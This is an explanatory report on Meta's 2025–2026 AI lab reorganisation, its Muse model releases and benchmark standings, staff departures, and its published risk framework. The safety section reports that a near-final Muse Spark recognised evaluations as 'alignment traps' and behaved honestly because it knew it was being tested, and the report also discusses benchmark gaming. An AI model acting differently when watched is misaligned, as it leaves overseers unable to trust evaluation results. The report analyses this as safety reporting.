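In August, Meta dissolved its AGI division and organized MSL into four groups. TBD Lab would build the large models, FAIR would do longer-term research, a third group would work on products and applied research, and a fourth would run the computing infrastructure. The Decoder reported that FAIR's job now included developing new ideas for large-scale model training when needed.

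The change made it clearer that TBD Lab's models came first. FAIR had long pursued its own questions, but Meta now expected it to help with those models, which was the work Zhao knew best. LeCun kept his title, but his group now had a supporting role. He left Meta at the end of 2025.

It was less clear what Zhao controlled. His title covered all of MSL, but none of the four groups was specifically his. According to SuanNi's summary in *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, Wang later said that Friedman led products and applied research, Daniel Gross ran computing infrastructure, FAIR did exploratory work, and Zhao set the scientific agenda. Zhao's responsibility thus cut across the departments that Friedman and Gross ran. That can be a powerful position if the department heads accept the agenda. But it is unclear from this description who would have prevailed if Zhao and LeCun had disagreed about FAIR's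 research, or whether Zhao could overrule Wang on how to train a model.

Another overlap appeared in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a separate unit under the Meta executive Maher Saba was working alongside MSL to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang. The unit's work was also close to Zhao's specialty, although a "data engine" could collect data from people and products as well as generate it with models.

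### Zhao's position in 2026

The notes to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a podcast interview with Wang from May 13, list Zhao among Meta's AI leaders, along with Friedman and Gross. A profile from July 2026 still called him chief scientist. There is no public sign that he has left the post since, but also no direct confirmation from the autumn that he still holds it.

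In June, Meta appointed Dawn Song, a computer security professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Her title is vice president of AI research, and she reports to Friedman, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, calls her "research chief", which could be misread as meaning that she had replaced Zhao. The 机器之心 article calls Friedman the head of MSL, but that job belonged to Wang. It also relays a report that Denny Zhou, who founded the reasoning team for Google's Gemini models, had joined TBD Lab some months earlier. If so, Zhao was no longer the only person there who had helped lead a rival's work on reasoning.

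Zhao has said little in public about Meta's models, and Wang has done most of the explaining. In October 2026 alone, Wang discussed them on David Senra's show and, with Zuckerberg, on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint*. On Senra's show, he credited Friedman with the vision behind Muse, Meta's personal assistant app. Zhao's contribution to the underlying models is harder to trace, because Meta publishes much of its technical work under the company's name.

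Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) is the lab's clearest public statement on evaluation, but it is one of these unsigned posts, so it may or may not reflect Zhao's views. It addresses the complaint of "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at other work. Meta had reason to address this because critics had accused it of making Llama 4 look better than it was. The lab gave two of its models different amounts of time to reason and compared their scores on tasks it had focused on in post-training with their scores on tasks it had not.

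Both models did better on the unfamiliar tasks when they had more time. The newer one, Muse Wonder Full, also did better on them than its score on the familiar tasks would predict, based on the older model's results. Meta attributed this to a larger and stronger base model (the model before post-training). The comparison is a sensible way to look for benchmaxxing, but Meta chose both sets of tasks and compared only its own models. The results therefore support the claim that the newer model generalizes better than the older one, but don't show how either compares with models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

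## What did the hires build, who left, and what changed for safety?

In the June 30 memo, Zuckerberg said he aimed to reach the frontier of AI "in the next year or so", and Meta roughly did. Its first new model, Muse Spark, ranked in the top five in an independent comparison in April 2026, and by September an update trailed only Anthropic's models. How much the OpenAI recruits contributed is much harder to measure. Of the original ten, Jiahui Yu has the clearest documented role in specific Muse models, and he announced in August 2026 that he was leaving Meta.

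### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, just over nine months after the memo. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents it as the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" of the company's AI work. Muse Spark is a reasoning model that accepts text and images, uses tools, and can divide a hard problem among several agents working in parallel.

Muse Spark scored 52 on the index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs the same tests on every major model and combines the results. That score put it in the top five. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 at its release a year earlier. Llama 4 was not a reasoning model, so part of the jump reflects Meta's adoption of a method its rivals already used. Still, Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap to the leaders in one release.

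Fortune described the model as competitive but not ahead in every area. It led on HealthBench Hard, a difficult test of medical answers, with 42.8%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its training data for health questions, so doctors may have contributed as much to this result as AI researchers did. Meta acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and at long, multi-step tasks it has to do on its own.

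Meta also described how it tested its new recipe for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from bulk data. Its researchers trained a series of small models, measured how performance improved with computing power, and used the resulting curve to compare the new recipe with the old one. By that measure, the new recipe matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation.

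The results for reinforcement learning are closer to what the OpenAI recruits knew best. Meta tracked how often the model solved a problem on a single attempt, and how often it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Training can raise the first number while narrowing the model to one way of working, and then the second number stalls. Both rose on the training problems, following roughly

score = a + b × log(training steps),

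so each doubling of the training brought a similar gain. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems outside the training data.

Because Meta wanted to serve billions of people, it penalized long reasoning. In simplified form, training maximized

correctness − λ × thinking time,

where λ sets the price of thinking. On some tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with much shorter reasoning, and finally lengthened its reasoning again and did better still.

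### The models that followed

Meta launched its image generator, Muse Image, in the same week of July as an improved language model, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. It presented a video generator, Muse Video, at about the same time. Muse Spark 1.2 followed on August 5 and dealt with the weakness in coding. Meta said it had used much more computing power to train on coding tasks, used more varied practice environments, and trained the model together with Muse Code, its new coding agent (quoted in Willison, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026). The update tied Meta with SpaceXAI for third place among American laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

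Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis published *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) with the headline "Meta reaches the frontier". The generally available version of the model tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6. A version that reasoned for longer, which only some of Meta's partners could use, scored one point higher.

| Meta model | Release | Index score at the time | Highest-scoring rival in the same comparison |
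|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 52 | Meta placed in the top five |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5, 2026 | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, general release | September 2, 2026 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 12, 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because Artificial Analysis revised its index several times. It gave the original Muse Spark 52 points in April but 43 by August. The gap within each row is more informative, and it shrank from seven points in August to two in October.

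Muse Wonder and its stronger variant, Muse Wonder Full, are Meta's most capable models. According to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the two models led on seven of the 14 measures that Meta chose to publish, while Claude Opus 5.5 led on six. Some of Meta's leads were smaller than they looked. Meta reported a score of 57.5% for Muse Wonder Full on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, but the test's official ranking listed it at 53.1%, less than two points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta also led on a memory test that it ran itself.

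Muse Wonder Full had most of the top scores, but only people paying at least $50 a month for Muse Code could use it. The standard model, which developers could build into their own products, beat all three rivals in Meta's table on only four measures. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) rated the models as equal to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but expected pricing and weak support for businesses to hold them back.

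On October 28, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on a new version of its index. The firm had ranked Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* near the top in September, but its page on the model later showed 37 points, against a median of 44 for comparable models. Meta was therefore one of a handful of companies near the frontier in late 2026, but it did not lead overall.

Meta had also gone back to giving some models away. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an 816-billion-parameter model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. On November 9 Meta added Muse Ember, a small, cheap model for routine work by agents. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claims that Muse Ember matches the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

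### How much credit the hires deserve

The launch post for Muse Spark lists no contributors, and in October Meta credited Muse Wonder to "teams across Meta". Yu described his own part in a farewell post on X, saying he was proud of what the multimodal team had achieved on Muse Spark, Voice Mode, Muse Image and Muse Video, according to 凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). That fits his earlier job leading OpenAI's perception team. Zhao's technical contribution remains unclear, and the record for the other eight covers only their hiring.

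Meta made other changes in the same months. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data center (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). It also made the Scale AI deal, hired from other rivals, and rebuilt the first stage of training, which most of the OpenAI recruits did not specialize in.

Computing power alone is a poor explanation. Meta already had a great deal of it in early 2025, when Llama 4 disappointed. New people and new methods must have mattered too, and the recruits from OpenAI were the obvious source of experience with reasoning models. They probably saved Meta some time, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had built reasoning models without them, so Meta might well have caught up later anyway.

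### Who stayed and who left

Public evidence settles the later whereabouts of only two of the original ten.

| Name | Status at Meta | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas Beyer | Not established | Own post on joining, June 2025 |
| Alexander Kolesnikov | Not established | Beyer's post, June 2025 |
| Xiaohua Zhai | Not established | Beyer's post, June 2025 |
| Trapit Bansal | Not established | June 30 memo, 2025 |
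| Jiahui Yu | Announced departure | Own post, mid-August 2026 |
| Shuchao Bi | Not established | June 30 memo, 2025 |
| Shengjia Zhao | Still chief scientist in July 2026 | Profile, July 2026 |
| Hongyu Ren | Not established | June 30 memo, 2025 |
| Huiwen Chang | Not established | June 30 memo, 2025 |
| Ji Lin | Not established | June 30 memo, 2025 |

"Not established" doesn't suggest that someone left, because people who stay in a job seldom announce it, while the departure of a famous recruit tends to make news. When 凤凰网 listed prominent exits from Meta in August 2026, it included Yu but none of the other nine. The list also omitted known departures, so it is weak evidence that the others stayed.

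Yu had been at Meta for a year and two months. He wrote that he would found a company to work on something he had come to see as vital to humanity's future and that hardly anyone was exploring, but he did not say what it was. On a typical four-year vesting schedule, he would have given up most of his shares by leaving then, so he presumably valued the new company highly.

The quickest to leave were Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, who were not among the original ten and returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining Meta in 2025. Zhao reportedly almost did the same. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta had hired from Apple, moved to OpenAI in February 2026. Pengchuan Zhang, a Meta research scientist, also moved to OpenAI that month, to work on robotics and models of the physical world.

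Andrew Tulloch left Meta in September 2026. He had reportedly turned down an enormous offer from the company before joining it from Thinking Machines Lab. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person briefed on the matter, who said Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant. His reasons are unclear.

Only one of the ten recruits is known to have left in fourteen months, which is not many for an industry where people change employers so often, although the true number could be higher. 凤凰网 therefore went too far in concluding that Zuckerberg's strategy of keeping people with very high pay was failing. Meta was also still hiring from OpenAI. About ten days after Yu's announcement, a source confirmed to Fried (*Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026) that Metz was joining MSL and would report to Wang. Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking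 Machines in 2024 and returned earlier in 2026, so this was his third move in about two years.

### Competition and know-how

Zuckerberg's June 30 memo described the recruits only by their work on AI capabilities, such as building voice modes and reasoning models. He gave none of them a safety role. The main worry about such hiring is that it strengthens another competitor, making it harder for the leading companies to slow down together if their systems become dangerous.

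Forlini (2026) makes a version of this argument about the models in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Some people in the industry hoped that the leading companies would agree to "pace" the frontier. Forlini argues that Meta's arrival ended that hope, because coordination fails if one party refuses to take part, and Zuckerberg wants AI to advance faster. As a crude illustration, if each company independently had an 80% chance of joining an agreement, four companies would all join 41% of the time, and five would all join only 33% of the time.

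Forlini also asks whether pacing was ever realistic. If it wasn't, Meta's arrival did little to prevent it. The argument also doesn't apply directly to the 2025 hires, who strengthened an existing competitor, since Meta was already spending tens of billions of dollars on AI before they joined. How much they added to the race depends on how much later Meta would have caught up without them.

Recruiting can also spread know-how. A researcher who has run a very large training project knows which ideas failed, and that knowledge can save a new employer months of work even if the researcher takes no documents or code. Metz is a good example of how quickly such experience can circulate. If methods spread this way, a laboratory that withholds a dangerous technique can't count on keeping it secret. But Meta's release of model weights spreads capabilities much more widely than a dozen job changes,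 since anyone with enough hardware can use the weights.

The same process has benefits. More competition can lower prices, and in September the public version of Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with about $0.95 for the OpenAI and SpaceXAI models with the same score. Researchers can plausibly also take good safety practices with them, but there is little evidence that the OpenAI recruits did. The closest is Zhao's remark in July 2025 that he looked forward to aligning superintelligence.

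A clearer example of borrowed practice is PropensityBench, which puts models in simulated high-stakes situations. Meta used it to test Muse Spark before release. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Scale AI developed it together, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Meta's ties to Scale may have helped it adopt the test, although it could also have done so without them.

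### What Meta published about risk

Meta introduced a rewritten risk policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), on the day it released Muse Spark. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The section on loss of control was new. Meta tests each model before and after adding safeguards, and releases it if the remaining risk is low enough under the policy.

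Meta reported that Muse Spark fell within safe margins in every category. It also reported a less reassuring result from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. Apollo found that a near-final version recognized that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it.

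If a model behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested, it may behave differently in ordinary use, so good results on such tests are less reassuring. In a follow-up, Meta found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behavior on a small number of alignment tests, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. Meta decided that this was no reason to delay the release. It deserves credit for publishing the finding, which weakens some of the evidence that the model was safe.

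According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, the mode that runs several agents at once stayed at the same risk thresholds as the ordinary Muse Spark. Later models came closer to Meta's limits. In July, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached its "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. The company judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in all three areas. According to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시*, Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for Muse Wonder without safeguards, so before releasing it, the company added classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests.

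In September, Meta held back Muse Spark 1.3's longest reasoning mode from general release until it had finished more safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). The delay is a modest sign that safety testing could affect a launch, although some partners already had access.

Safeguards like these work best when a model stays on Meta's own servers, as Muse Wonder does. Anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can run it without Meta's classifiers. Removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse still help, but users can weaken the refusals with further training.

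Meta's July report lists the preparedness, red-teaming, alignment and security teams as its authors and Nathaniel Li as the contact. None of the published safety material connects this work to the researchers who came from OpenAI in 2025. They may have helped, since post-training affects both what a model can do and what it refuses to do, but this is a guess based on their job descriptions.

By November 2026, Wang was much more alarmed in public. He warned that superintelligence could disempower humanity or drive it extinct, and said that "we should not be okay with a handover of society to AI", Euronews reported on November 23. He was responding to Anthropic's Claude solving a famous mathematics problem, and the reported warning did not concern Meta's recruiting. Meta reportedly also supported an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.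 That is hard to reconcile with Forlini's account, six weeks earlier, of a company that would not slow down.
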